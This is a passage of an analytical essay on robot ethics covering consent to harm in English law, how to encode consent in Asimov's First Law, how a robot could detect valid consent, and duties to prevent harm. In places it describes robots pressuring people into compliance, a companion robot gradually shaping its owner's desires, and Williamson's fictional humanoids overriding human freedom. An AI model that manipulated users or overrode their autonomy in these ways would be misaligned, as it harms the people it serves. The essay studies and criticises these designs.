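Parliament has since put the majority's rule into statute. Under section 71 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, consent is not a defence to inflicting actual bodily harm or worse for anyone's sexual gratification. The section does not change the law on surgery or sport. Consent also remains a defence when someone knowingly risks catching a sexually transmitted infection, because, according to the government's *Consent to serious harm for sexual gratification not a defence*, punishing their partner would interfere too much with personal autonomy. The section covers England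 and Wales, and Northern Ireland followed with the *Justice (Sexual Offences and Trafficking Victims) Act (Northern Ireland) 2022*.

The government acted after a campaign by the group We Can't Consent to This, which had counted 60 women in the UK killed by men who blamed rough sex gone wrong. The group claimed that over five years this defence succeeded in seven of the 17 killings of women that reached trial, usually with the man convicted of manslaughter instead of murder. A woman who has been killed can't dispute the man's claim that she consented. This seems to me a stronger argument than Lord Templeman's appeal to cruelty, because it depends only on consent being hard to check afterwards, not on consent being worthless.

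Critics of these limits have found several inconsistencies. Ayesha (2026) points out that the offence of causing actual bodily harm requires an underlying assault or battery, so if consent makes the touching lawful, it is unclear what the more serious offence is based on. The Student Lawyer contrasts *Brown* with *R v Wilson*, in which a husband who had branded his initials on his wife at her request escaped conviction. It also cites the Law Commission's observation that people could lawfully consent to flagellation for religious reasons but not for sexual ones. Strangulation has a different rule under section 70 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, which makes consent a defence unless serious harm results and the person responsible intended it or was reckless about it.

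How much section 71 achieves is also uncertain. BJCL's *Rejecting The 'Rough Sex' Defence* notes that the section largely repeats earlier case law. *Reacting to Rough Sex* (2022) suggests that the campaigners were celebrating a symbolic effect more than a practical one. That is plausible, since *Brown* was already the law during the trials they complained about.

Section 71 applies to a person who inflicts serious harm on "another person". It may not cover a man who orders his own robot to hurt him, because that could count as using a tool on himself. If an employee of the maker is steering the robot remotely, as happens with some household humanoids, another person is clearly involved, and the employee could be prosecuted. The position of a company that sells a robot for this purpose is less clear. Whatever the philosophical merits of *Brown*, a cautious company would keep the robot's force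 below the level of actual bodily harm.

### Three ways to write consent into the rule

A designer who wants the rule to account for consent could write it into the definition of harm, so that "harm" means a setback the person has not validly consented to. This definition resembles Hobbes's use of "injury" and Feinberg's narrower sense of harm.

Consent can instead be an exception to the rule against harming people. The injury is still a harm, but the robot may cause it if the person validly consents and the injury is of a permitted kind. Calo's answer has this form, as does the English list of lawful activities.

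The remaining option is to let consent change the default. Normally the robot would compare a woman's condition with being unhurt. Once she has agreed to an act, it would instead compare her condition with how that act, properly done, would have left her. Lord Mustill's choice of starting point has a similar effect in law, because the agreed act no longer needs a special justification.

An example shows how the three versions differ. Suppose a woman scores 1 if she is unhurt and 0.9 after the pain she has agreed to, counting pain and injury but not her enjoyment. If the robot keeps to the agreement, there is a permitted harm of 0.1 under the exception and no harm under the other two versions. If it hits too hard and leaves her at 0.7, the changed default gives a harm of 0.2, the excess over what she agreed to. The definition and the exception both give 0.3, because she didn't consent to a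 blow that hard.

| Case | Consent inside the definition | Consent as an exception | Consent changes the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery | The cut is no harm | The cut is a permitted harm | Only a badly made cut is a harm |
| Contact sport | Unclear if she accepted only a risk of injury | An injury within the rules is a permitted harm | Only an injury from foul play is a harm |
| Consensual pain | No harm up to the agreed level | A permitted harm, up to a ceiling | Only the excess is a harm |
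| Request for a lasting injury | No harm | Forbidden if it is above the ceiling | No harm, unless the default has a floor |

All three versions let the robot perform planned surgery, but they differ in what it owes the patient afterwards. If the cut is not a harm, the rule gives the robot no reason to relieve the pain or monitor the wound, unless the patient made such care part of the agreement. The exception still counts the cut as a harm, which fits Shiffrin's view that a justified harm still calls for a remedy. The changed default would also fail to count nerve damage caused by bad luck in a competent operation as a harm, just as a default of standard treatment fails to count a rare allergic reaction.

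Emergencies are a problem for any definition that relies on consent alone. An unconscious man can't agree to anything, so if harm means a setback without consent, operating on him is a harm and the robot must not do it. But the inaction clause requires the robot to save him. English law treats such patients as if they had consented, and a robot would need an explicit rule that does the same.

In contact sport, it can be unclear what a person has agreed to. Lord Mustill distinguished between agreeing to the injury that occurs, agreeing to a lesser injury, and agreeing only to an activity that carries a risk. Someone who spars with a robot accepts the risk of losing a tooth without agreeing to lose one. If the definition of harm includes consent, the designer has to decide whether accepting the risk is enough. If it isn't, a robot that throws a fair punch may still have broken the rule against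 harm. The other two versions can use the rules of the sport to determine which punches are fair.

Sport also shows that an exception has to cover both halves of the First Law. If a designer added "except with consent" only to the ban on injuring, the inaction clause would still require a robot watching its owner box to stop the match. If the robot were the one boxing with him, it would be allowed to injure him but also required to prevent the harm. Redefining "harm" would solve this for the inaction clause, but "injure" in the other half would have to be redefined too.

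If consent means that whipping is not a harm, the First Law no longer forbids a robot to whip someone who asks for it, and the Second Law requires the robot to obey. Consent between people creates no such duty, since a surgeon or a sexual partner may always decline. An exception for consent can be written as a permission, so that the robot may hurt someone who asks but doesn't have to. The other versions would need a separate rule allowing the robot to refuse.

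The exception is the hardest of the three to write, because somebody has to list the permitted injuries, and Lord Mustill's failure to explain boxing suggests that no single principle will produce the list. It is still the best choice for a robot, because it keeps a record of every injury, and buyers and regulators can read the list and object to it. The designer can also use the changed default to measure how far the robot went beyond what its owner agreed to.

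The list matters most when someone asks for a lasting injury, such as the removal of a healthy finger. If consent is part of the definition, the only way to refuse on grounds of harm is to claim that the person's consent is invalid, which may be untrue and is insulting if they have thought about it carefully. An exception for consent can instead be limited to less serious injuries, though it is harder to decide where the limit should be. Older English law did not let anyone consent to a maim, an injury that made a man less able to fight, because it deprived the king of a soldier. By that test, as one Victorian judge noted, knocking out a front tooth was a maim but cutting off a nose was not. Permanence is also a poor test, because it would rule out tattoos and kidney donation. In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a customer's consent was no defence for a tattooist who had removed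 the customer's ear, and refused to treat extreme body modification the same way as tattooing.

A robot outside a hospital could reasonably be limited to less serious injuries than the law lets people consent to. It might inflict only injuries that heal by themselves, with a few listed exceptions such as pierced ears. Feinberg would object if the state imposed this limit on what consenting adults do to each other, since it would take the choice away from them. A robot's refusal takes away much less, because the man who wants his finger removed can still go to a surgeon, who can ask him why and may also refuse.

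## How could a robot tell that a person validly consents?

If a robot may hurt people only with their consent, it has to recognise when that consent is valid. A man who says "go on" validly consents only if he has the capacity to decide, knows what he is agreeing to, is free from pressure and hasn't since changed his mind. If he is drunk, for example, he may lack that capacity.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, took these conditions from the law and asked what a robot would need in order to respect them. They point out that actual consent is a state of mind, and that words and gestures are only evidence of it. Someone can therefore reasonably believe that a person consents when she doesn't, which lawyers call apparent consent. For example, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who hates being touched but doesn't say so. The patient hasn't actually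 consented, but the nurse has good reason to think she has, because blood pressure checks are a normal part of a doctor's visit. There are hardly any customs yet about what a household robot may do to people, so there is less reason for a robot to treat silence as consent.

| Condition | What the robot would have to find out | Why this is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Whether she can understand and weigh this decision now | Confusion comes and goes, and a fluent "yes" can hide it |
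| Information | Whether she knows what will happen, what could go wrong and who is watching or steering | She may hear an explanation without taking it in |
| Freedom from pressure | Whether she feels able to say no | The pressure may come from the robot, or from a relative in the next room |
| No withdrawal | Whether she still agrees | She may be unable to speak or move |

Reading out the facts does not ensure that a person understands what they are agreeing to. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, mention patients who agree to a "tissue removal" without realising that they will lose a whole organ. Similarly, a woman who agrees to let a robot wash her has not agreed to let a stranger in a headset do it by steering the robot remotely. *Designing consensual mediated social touch interactions* (2025) reports that products for touching people at a distance are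 already on sale, with no standards to ensure consent.

Pressure is harder to detect because the robot may be causing it. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people knew they could quit a series of menial tasks at any time. When they tried to, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some explained that they didn't think a robot could respond to anything unexpected. Touch can add to the pressure. Hoffmann and Krämer studied 48 students, some of whom a small humanoid robot patted on the hand during a counselling conversation. According to Neuroscience News' *A Touch From a Conversing Robot Is Linked to Positive Emotional State*, nobody pulled away, and the students it touched were more likely to comply with its request.

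Even well-meant encouragement can become pressure. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked what a robot should do when a care home resident refuses to go to therapy. Everyone agreed that the resident decides, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident first. A robot can ask 20 times without tiring, while a nurse usually gives up after two refusals. A sensible limit might be one reminder and one attempt to persuade.

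### Asking first

The simplest way to get consent is to ask for it. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants often wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, but they also welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full. A robot that asked before every movement would exhaust its owner, who would soon say yes without listening.

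A standing permission lets a robot act without asking each time. A man might tell his robot, for example, that it may always steady him by the elbow. Such permissions need limits, but people usually leave them unsaid. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a diner who holds out his arms when the head waiter asks, "May I?" He has agreed to let the waiter take his coat, but a body search would be an outrage.

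*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that bathes people in bed. It asked 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of them with disabilities, which of 37 body regions a robot could touch. For practical help, people most often chose their arms, hands and back, and rarely their buttocks or genitals. The robot's starting limit for each region is 70% of the force at which pain begins, reduced further where fewer people accepted touch. This is a cautious starting point, but the respondents can't consent for the person being bathed. A proper bath also includes the regions that respondents rarely chose, so the robot would have to ask the person about those separately.

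### The robot nurse experiment

An experiment at Georgia Tech found that people do not necessarily want to know before a robot touches them. Chen, King and colleagues reported it in *Touched by a robot* (2011) and gave a fuller account in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (2013). Fifty-six students, half of them women, lay one at a time on a bed in a mock hospital room. A robot called Cody reached out, wiped the student's forearm with a towel-covered hand and withdrew.

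Cody moved the same way for everyone, and only its words and their timing differed. It told half the students that it was cleaning their arm, and the others that everything would be all right and that they were doing well. Half of each group heard this before the touch and half afterwards, which made four groups of 14.

The robot's apparent intention made a large difference. Ten of the 28 students who heard the comforting words agreed that they would have preferred Cody not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 who thought it was cleaning them. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, students who heard Cody speak before it touched them reported more arousal. They also felt less positive and wished more strongly that it hadn't touched them, although these two differences weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sudden voice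 startled people. Fifteen students said they would have liked a warning, and 11 of them hadn't had one.

This is weak evidence against asking permission. "I am going to rub your arm" announces the touch without asking for an answer. The comforting words didn't mention touch, so half of the students in the "warning" condition had no spoken warning of it. All the students had signed consent forms and heard that contact with the robot was a risk, but none knew that Cody would touch them deliberately. All 56 let it touch them a second time, including the 11 who would have preferred no touch, so a robot that took their stillness for agreement would have been wrong about one student in five.

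Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found a similar preference for practical touch when 163 people watched videos of a robot with a patient. Viewers who saw the robot touch the patient rated the touch 7.3 out of 9 for appropriateness when it took his temperature, and 4.5 when it patted his arm to comfort him. But the robot asked him to hold out his arm for the temperature reading and patted him without asking, so the request may explain some of the difference.

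Asking first seems to help when one person touches another. LMU's *May I touch you?* (2024) reports that people found touch more pleasant when they had been asked for consent. The article's example is a doctor who lets a patient choose where on the arm to be touched, a choice Cody never offered.

### Safe words and stop controls

In BDSM, "no" and "please stop" may be part of the performance, so partners often agree on a safe word that really means stop. Two researchers quoted in Gizmodo Australia doubted that a safe word would be enough with a robot. Ruth Aylett wouldn't want her safety to depend on speech recognition. Noreen Herzfeld, who studies science and religion, said a safe word would be easy to program, but that there are always unforeseen circumstances in which someone can't say it. A human partner might still notice that something is wrong.

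If a robot misses the word one time in 50, saying it twice would reduce the risk to one in 2,500 only if the two failures were independent. They usually aren't, because something like loud music or a hand over the mouth would spoil both attempts.

Physical signals work without speech. *In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2022) describes HuggieBot, a hugging robot that ends a hug when the person lets go of its back or leans against its arms. Its arms are also weak enough for the person to push away. An earlier hugging robot from another team couldn't tell when to let go of people who put their arms around it without touching it, so an experimenter had to free them.

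A safer design would stop the robot whenever it receives no signal. The robot could continue only while the person squeezes a handle, so that it stops if she faints. This would also help someone who can't speak, provided she has a reliable grip. Without one, a spasm could keep her hand closed when she wants to let go, or a weak grip could interrupt the robot every few seconds.

Force sensors can't detect whether a person consents. The caregiving robots in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) make an emergency stop when the measured force exceeds a limit, which protects people from injury. But a robot could stroke a woman's hair against her will with a force far below any such limit.

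### Reading the body

Sarathy and colleagues classify the signs of consent by whether they grant, deny or revoke it, attach a condition to it, or postpone the decision. A diner who holds a palm over her glass and says "not yet" has postponed the decision, so the waiter should come back later. A robot would have to identify both the kind of sign and the action it refers to.

Current robots can't recognize valid consent reliably enough. HuggieBot's software distinguished between holding, rubbing, patting and squeezing with 88% accuracy, so it misread about one gesture in eight. Mistaking a pat for a rub does no damage, but a hand on a robot's chest can be a caress or an attempt to push it away. Physiological signals are no easier to interpret. In the Georgia Tech experiment, the students' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose while the robot Cody was wiping their arms, regardless of what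 it had said or when. Skin conductance therefore couldn't have been used to distinguish willing students from unwilling ones.

A deliberate gesture in answer to a question is much better evidence of consent than an involuntary sign such as sweating or a stiffening back. Block and colleagues recommend that a hugging robot invite the person and wait for her to walk towards it before closing its arms. Involuntary signs could still make the robot pause and ask, but they should never count as permission.

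### Dementia, proxies and decisions made in advance

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers insisted on informed consent and worried particularly about getting it from psychiatric patients. Sarathy and colleagues say that the law treats "the mentally disordered" as unable to consent. English law is less sweeping, because under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 adults are presumed to have capacity, and it is assessed separately for each decision. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice.

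A woman with dementia may be able to agree to hand cream in the morning but not in the evening, when she is more confused, and may never be able to agree to a robot recording her. The robot can ask shortly before it acts and have her explain in her own words what it is about to do. This test would reveal some misunderstandings, but people who understand and have trouble speaking would also fail it, so the robot should refer doubtful cases to someone who knows the person.

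Someone who can't validly consent can still resist or assent, which means going along willingly. Assent isn't enough on its own, because she may be willing without understanding what is happening. But if she pulls her arm away from a washcloth, the robot should stop and find out why, whether or not she has the capacity to consent. The water may be cold, or she may be frightened, and she may accept the bath an hour later.

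A proxy can consent to some things for a person who lacks capacity. In England, a daughter with the right power of attorney can agree to care for her mother once her mother lacks capacity, if the care is in her mother's best interests. The daughter can't feel when the robot's grip hurts her mother, so her permission doesn't remove the need to watch for resistance. The Mental Capacity Act doesn't allow anyone to consent to sexual relations on another person's behalf. It is unclear whether using a sex robot counts as sexual relations, but a care home would be wise to assume that it does.

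People can also decide in advance. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier decisions of a competent person should govern her care after she develops dementia, because she can no longer judge what is good for her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this could sacrifice a contented patient's interests to values she no longer holds. The dispute would bear on what a care robot should do if a woman had signed a statement allowing it to bathe her even if she later protested. In *R v JA* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected advance consent to sex, ruling that a person must be conscious throughout so that she can change her mind.

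That reasoning also applies when a robot gives the bath. The woman's earlier statement is a good reason for the robot to start, since it shows she didn't object to a machine washing her. But it doesn't give the robot much reason to continue while she fights it off, because she couldn't have known beforehand how frightening the robot would seem.

### A wish the robot has shaped

A person may meet all the usual conditions for valid consent (she is competent, knows the risks and can stop whenever she likes) and still want something only because her companion robot suggested it. For example, a robot might mention every few evenings how much couples enjoy tying each other up, and after six months its owner might ask it to tie her up.

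Berzuk and colleagues report that one robot got people to reveal intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. They also cite Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo, who argue that designers can create vulnerability and that it is not a fixed status. DiPaola and Calo draw a comparison with bars, which have a legal duty to protect their customers because they profit from selling drinks that weaken customers' resistance to buying more. The same argument applies to a robot's maker, especially one that sells the restraints.

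Human partners shape each other's desires too, and this doesn't usually make their consent invalid. The philosopher John Christman proposed in the early 1990s that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. A robot could help her judge this by showing her a record of who first raised the subject, how often it came up and what the company earns from it. But months of influence may also have changed how she judges the record. Her judgment would be more trustworthy after a week away from the robot or a talk with a friend.

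A designer could reduce the problem by forbidding the robot to be the first to suggest anything that could injure its owner. The robot might still influence her by sounding more affectionate whenever she mentioned such an activity, but an inspector could at least check the record for direct suggestions.

### Whether to stop when in doubt

A robot will often be unsure whether someone consents. Let p be the probability that she does, w the badness of touching her if she doesn't, and b the value of the touch if she does. Touching her is better than holding back only if pb > (1 − p)w, that is, if p > w/(w + b). If an unwanted pat on the shoulder is nine times as bad as a welcome one is good, the robot should be more than 90% sure before it pats her.

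The formula explains why a robot should usually hold back when the benefit is small, but it can justify acting on much weaker evidence when the benefit is large. Sarathy and colleagues describe presumed consent, as when someone pushes a person out of the path of a car because she would surely have agreed if there had been time to ask. But the formula shouldn't be applied to someone who has already said no, since a large enough b would let the robot ignore her refusal. It also leaves out asking, which is usually the best option. In *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025), a 69-year-old participant wanted a robot to stop immediately when told to, and only then ask whether to change what it was doing or give up.

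Stopping immediately can be dangerous. Suppose a care robot is halfway through lifting a man from his bed into a wheelchair when he shouts "Stop!" If the robot freezes, he is left hanging with its arms pressing into his ribs. Madan and colleagues' bathing robot responds to a complaint by moving its arm to a safe position and adjusting its plans before it resumes. That works well when the robot is washing someone with a sponge, but a robot that moved its arms away in the middle of a lift would drop the man.

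The man has withdrawn his consent to the transfer, but he presumably doesn't want to fall. The robot should tell him that it is putting him down and do so by the quickest safe route. He hasn't consented to those last few seconds of contact, but they are justified because letting go would be worse. That doesn't entitle the robot to finish the transfer on the grounds that it is nearly done.

Much of this depends on preparation. The maker can require the robot to be able to lower the man safely at every point in the lift. While his weight is still on the mattress and the robot can still stop safely, it can tell him how long it would take to put him down and ask once more for his consent. If the bed and the wheelchair are equally close when he shouts, the robot should choose the bed, because he may have been refusing to go to the chair.

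## When does a robot's inaction allow harm?

A robot that freezes while lifting a man can hurt him by doing nothing further. The First Law's inaction clause also applies to harms that the robot had no part in. Two stories published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947 describe robots with no duty to prevent such harms and robots with an unlimited duty to prevent them.

### "Little Lost Robot"

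In "Little Lost Robot", Asimov describes a research base where technicians sometimes have to work briefly in weak gamma radiation. Half an hour is safe, but the robots rush in to drag them out because a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. A slightly stronger field destroys the robot before it reaches him. Ordering the robots to stay out doesn't work, because the First Law outranks obedience. The base therefore obtains a few robots whose First Law forbids harming people but lacks the inaction clause.

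One of these robots disappears when an irritated physicist tells it to lose itself. It hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same model, and Susan Calvin's first advice is to destroy all 63. When Bogert can't see how a robot that still may not harm anyone could be dangerous, Calvin explains that it could release a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to snatch the weight away in time. Letting go would not break the law, because the robot could still prevent the harm. Once the weight was falling, only gravity would be acting on it, and the robot could change its mind and not catch it.

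Calvin's argument works only if the law treats the two steps separately. Dropping a weight on a man and leaving it to fall is, taken as a whole, a way of killing him. The English case *R v Miller* (1983) involved a similar sequence. A squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because a person who realises that he has started a fire must do what he can about it. Requiring a robot to deal with dangers it has created would close Calvin's loophole and still allow it to leave the technicians alone.

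The ordinary robots in the story don't attempt every rescue either. Calvin has a man sit under a falling weight, which a force beam knocks aside at the last moment. In each of ten trials, all 63 robots spring forward, although they must soon have realised that he was safe. When she then tells them that electric cables in their path would kill them, none of them moves. One had suggested to the others the night before that a robot that died on the way would save nobody and could not help the next person in danger. Asimov's law doesn't include this exception, but it is sensible, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

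### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson imagined the opposite problem in *With Folded Hands* (1947), published four months later. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town where a man named Underhill sells clumsier machines. The humanoids' Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid politely explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

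The humanoids also rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only they can open. In the version of the story in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, their inventor, Sledge, tells him that on other planets they have forbidden most active sports. They have also forbidden science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They use drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery on people who can't be happy under their care. A man who had once tried to shoot Sledge woke from the surgery with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids.

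The humanoids work as designed and aren't malicious. Their directive requires them to act on any risk, however small, without considering what people lose by being protected. Even when the chance of dying on a drive is tiny, a humanoid can reduce it by taking the wheel.

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, see the same danger in real care robots. A machine told to serve, obey and protect might conclude that it should stop us from doing anything, since the less we do, the less likely we are to get hurt. They doubt that any list of rules could foresee every situation, and they are probably right, but a few general conditions can limit a duty to prevent harm without listing every situation.

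### Doing and allowing

The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events from allowing one already under way to continue. In one of her examples, rescuers hurrying to save five people are permitted to leave behind one person who also needs help, but not to drive over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. One person dies in either case, but the rescuers kill someone only in the second.

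James Rachels, an American philosopher, challenged this distinction in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels argued that Jones behaved no better than Smith, so the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in itself. The verdict on Jones seems right, but it may not extend to other omissions. Unlike most people who fail to prevent a death, Jones knew the boy was drowning, could have saved him by lifting his head, and would have lost nothing he was entitled to.

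A general duty to prevent harm also raises the problem of whom to hold responsible. Beckers and colleagues mention a neighbour who promises to water someone's plants and doesn't. Their definition of causation allows an omission to be a cause, so the neighbour can have caused the plants to die. But the postman and the king didn't water the plants either, and the plants would have lived if one of them had. The neighbour is different because her promise makes watering the plants the default against which to judge what she did. Similarly, when a man falls in his kitchen, no robot in the country has caught him, but at most one was responsible for doing so.

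### Knowledge, ability, cost and role

Philosophers and lawyers usually limit responsibility for omissions by asking whether someone knew of the danger, could have prevented it without an unreasonable burden, and had a special reason to do so, such as a job or a promise. Legal systems weigh these conditions differently. French law can punish anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger when they could have helped without risk to themselves or others. English law generally doesn't require a stranger to help, but it does place a duty on a parent or someone who has taken on the person's care.

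These conditions need some adjustment for robots. A human bystander's excuse for not helping is usually that it would risk her own life, and a robot has no comparable stake. If a designer counted only the risk to the rescuer, almost nothing would excuse the robot from intervening, and it would behave like Williamson's humanoids. The designer also has to count what the intervention takes from people, such as their privacy, their freedom, or the robot's help for someone else who is waiting.

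The knowledge condition could give makers a reason to build robots that notice less, such as a robot without a microphone, which can't hear someone fall. A better test would be what the robot should have been able to notice, given the job its maker sold it to do. That standard would be low for a robot vacuum cleaner and high for a robot advertised as a night-time carer.

Suppose a companion robot sees a woman rubbing her arms in her chair and does not fetch a blanket. If she can easily get up, the robot has only failed to make her more comfortable. If she can't stand and nobody will come before morning, a cold room could make her seriously ill, and a robot whose job is to look after her overnight has allowed that harm. A desk robot like ElliQ can't carry a blanket, but it could ask whether she is cold and offer to call someone.

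A robot that does not report a fall is harder to excuse, because the delay can be as dangerous as the fall. A man who can't get up may become dehydrated or develop pressure sores, and he may be unable to call for help. Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed people over 90 in Cambridge and found that many had call alarms, but most of those who lay on the floor for a long time had not used them. If a care robot hears a thud in the bathroom, it should at least ask whether the man is all right, and get help if he doesn't answer. Its duty is stronger still if his family cancelled his alarm service because the maker promised that the robot would detect falls. Its silence would then leave him worse off than if they had never bought it.

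The third robot switches off while a woman is choking. Switching off is an action, but its only effect is that the robot can no longer help. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that withdrawing aid can count as letting someone die when the person withdrawing it had provided it and it still needed further effort. By that reasoning, the robot allows the woman to come to harm, whereas a robot that unplugged a ventilator installed by someone else would be doing harm. But calling the shutdown an omission hardly excuses it. A robot assigned to watch her eat could have raised the alarm first, with almost no effort. If it had already begun to shut down before she choked, the mistake was its maker's, for letting it schedule an update during dinner. Human carers hand over to someone else before they leave, and a robot on duty could be required to do the same before it powers down.

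### A robot that predicts a fall

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot, called A after Asimov, that followed something close to the First Law. It moved around an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres containing a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

A relied on what the researchers called a consequence engine, a simulation of itself, H and the arena. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions that A could take next and predicted where each would leave both robots ten seconds later. To explain the idea, Winfield and colleagues describe a simpler case with four actions and a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

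| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Move ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

Under this rule, the robot first checks whether the human would be equally safe whatever it did. If so, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, causing a minor collision to prevent a fall.

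When there was only one proxy human, the robot kept it out of the hole every time. The robot set off towards its goal, turned aside when the simulation showed the proxy heading for the hole, and came close enough to make the proxy swerve. The robot then went on to its goal.

The researchers then added a second proxy human, H2, heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in a blog post with the same title. Robot A rescued one of the two in 16 runs and both in three. In the other 14, it rescued neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed it starting towards one proxy human, then turning towards the other, and losing too much time to reach either.

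The cause was that the engine started afresh every half second. This had helped in the easier test by correcting errors in the engine's predictions as A got closer to H, but it also meant that the engine didn't take into account whether A had already started a rescue. The successes came partly from chance differences in timing and position, which sometimes made one robot appear to be in danger first.

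Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2 but decided to leave that to ethicists. This seems too cautious for a balanced case like theirs. Choosing at random and keeping to the choice favours neither victim, and is clearly better than losing both. Asimov had given robots this solution in *The Robots of Dawn*, as a reader commented under Winfield's post. Choosing is harder when the victims differ. Pirni and colleagues imagine a fire in a patient's home while guests are visiting, and ask whether the care robot should prioritise its owner.

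The experiment shows that a machine can act on the inaction clause when someone has told it where the danger is and what counts as harm. A did not find the hole with its own sensors, and its simulation ran on a laptop nearby. The rule also has no minimum level of danger, so any difference in the human's safety, however slight, takes priority over the robot's other work. This doesn't matter in an empty arena with one hole, but in a house with stairs, knives and hot tea, a robot that responded to every small risk would hardly ever get to its other work.

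### Blame for standing by

Engineers often treat stopping as a robot's safest response. Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, note that a social robot facing a dilemma might often stop and take no action. Experiments suggest that people do not always accept this response.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people. The experiments used a version of the trolley problem, in which a human or robot can save several people from a runaway train by diverting it towards one other person. Participants expected a robot to divert the train more than they expected a human to, and blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. They generally thought a human was permitted to divert the train, but blamed him more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

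Three further studies in *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) found the same contrast in a stronger form. People blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one, but blamed a human more for the sacrifice. The participants seemed to be imagining a mechanical-looking robot. According to *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, when the researchers showed pictures, people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human and blamed it more for acting than for failing to act. People may therefore excuse a humanlike companion robot for an omission that they would blame on a mechanical-looking one.

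Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz reported parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*. But one experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* detected no difference between human and AI agents. Its 194 participants rated acting as less moral than not acting, with averages of about 38 and 64. They were rating morality, and blame may work differently, since someone can think two agents made equally bad choices and still blame one more.

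People also care about who caused an accident, not just how many lives a robot saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on rescues in which the rescuer had to save someone. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the accident as an emergency at sea caused by two drunk people. Participants did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for either choice.

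These experiments don't settle what a robot ought to do, and care robots rarely face anything like the trolley problem. A robot in the trolley problem has a good reason to do nothing, because acting would kill someone, but a care robot that ignores a fall has no such reason. Its maker should therefore expect little sympathy for the defence that the robot merely did nothing, though the experiments didn't test a case like that.

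### When someone mentions suicide

A companion robot's owner may be alone with it when he says he wants to die. The robot may not be able to assess how serious he is, and it can't guarantee his safety, but it can respond. Some governments now require companies that provide companion AI to plan for this.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for preventing a companion chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires a company to phone anyone, but from July 2027 SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many referrals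 they made.

The draft of China's rules on human-like AI, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, went further. If a user clearly said he intended to kill or harm himself, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies would also have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact.

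All three texts seem to have been written with chatbots in mind, but none of their definitions excludes a robot for having a body. New York's definition covers AI systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. ElliQ, which the state gives to older people, may well fit. California's covers AI with a natural-language interface that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or do anything likely to provoke an emotional response, which suggests that it includes talking companion robots. The Chinese draft covered emotional interaction through text, images, sound or video. Paro, which makes seal noises but doesn't speak, would probably fall outside the two American laws.

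A robot can also do more than a chatbot. A message with a phone number is of little use to a man who can't reach his phone, but a robot could place the call and stay beside him. If ability affects what counts as allowing harm, a law that requires only a referral sets a low standard for a robot.

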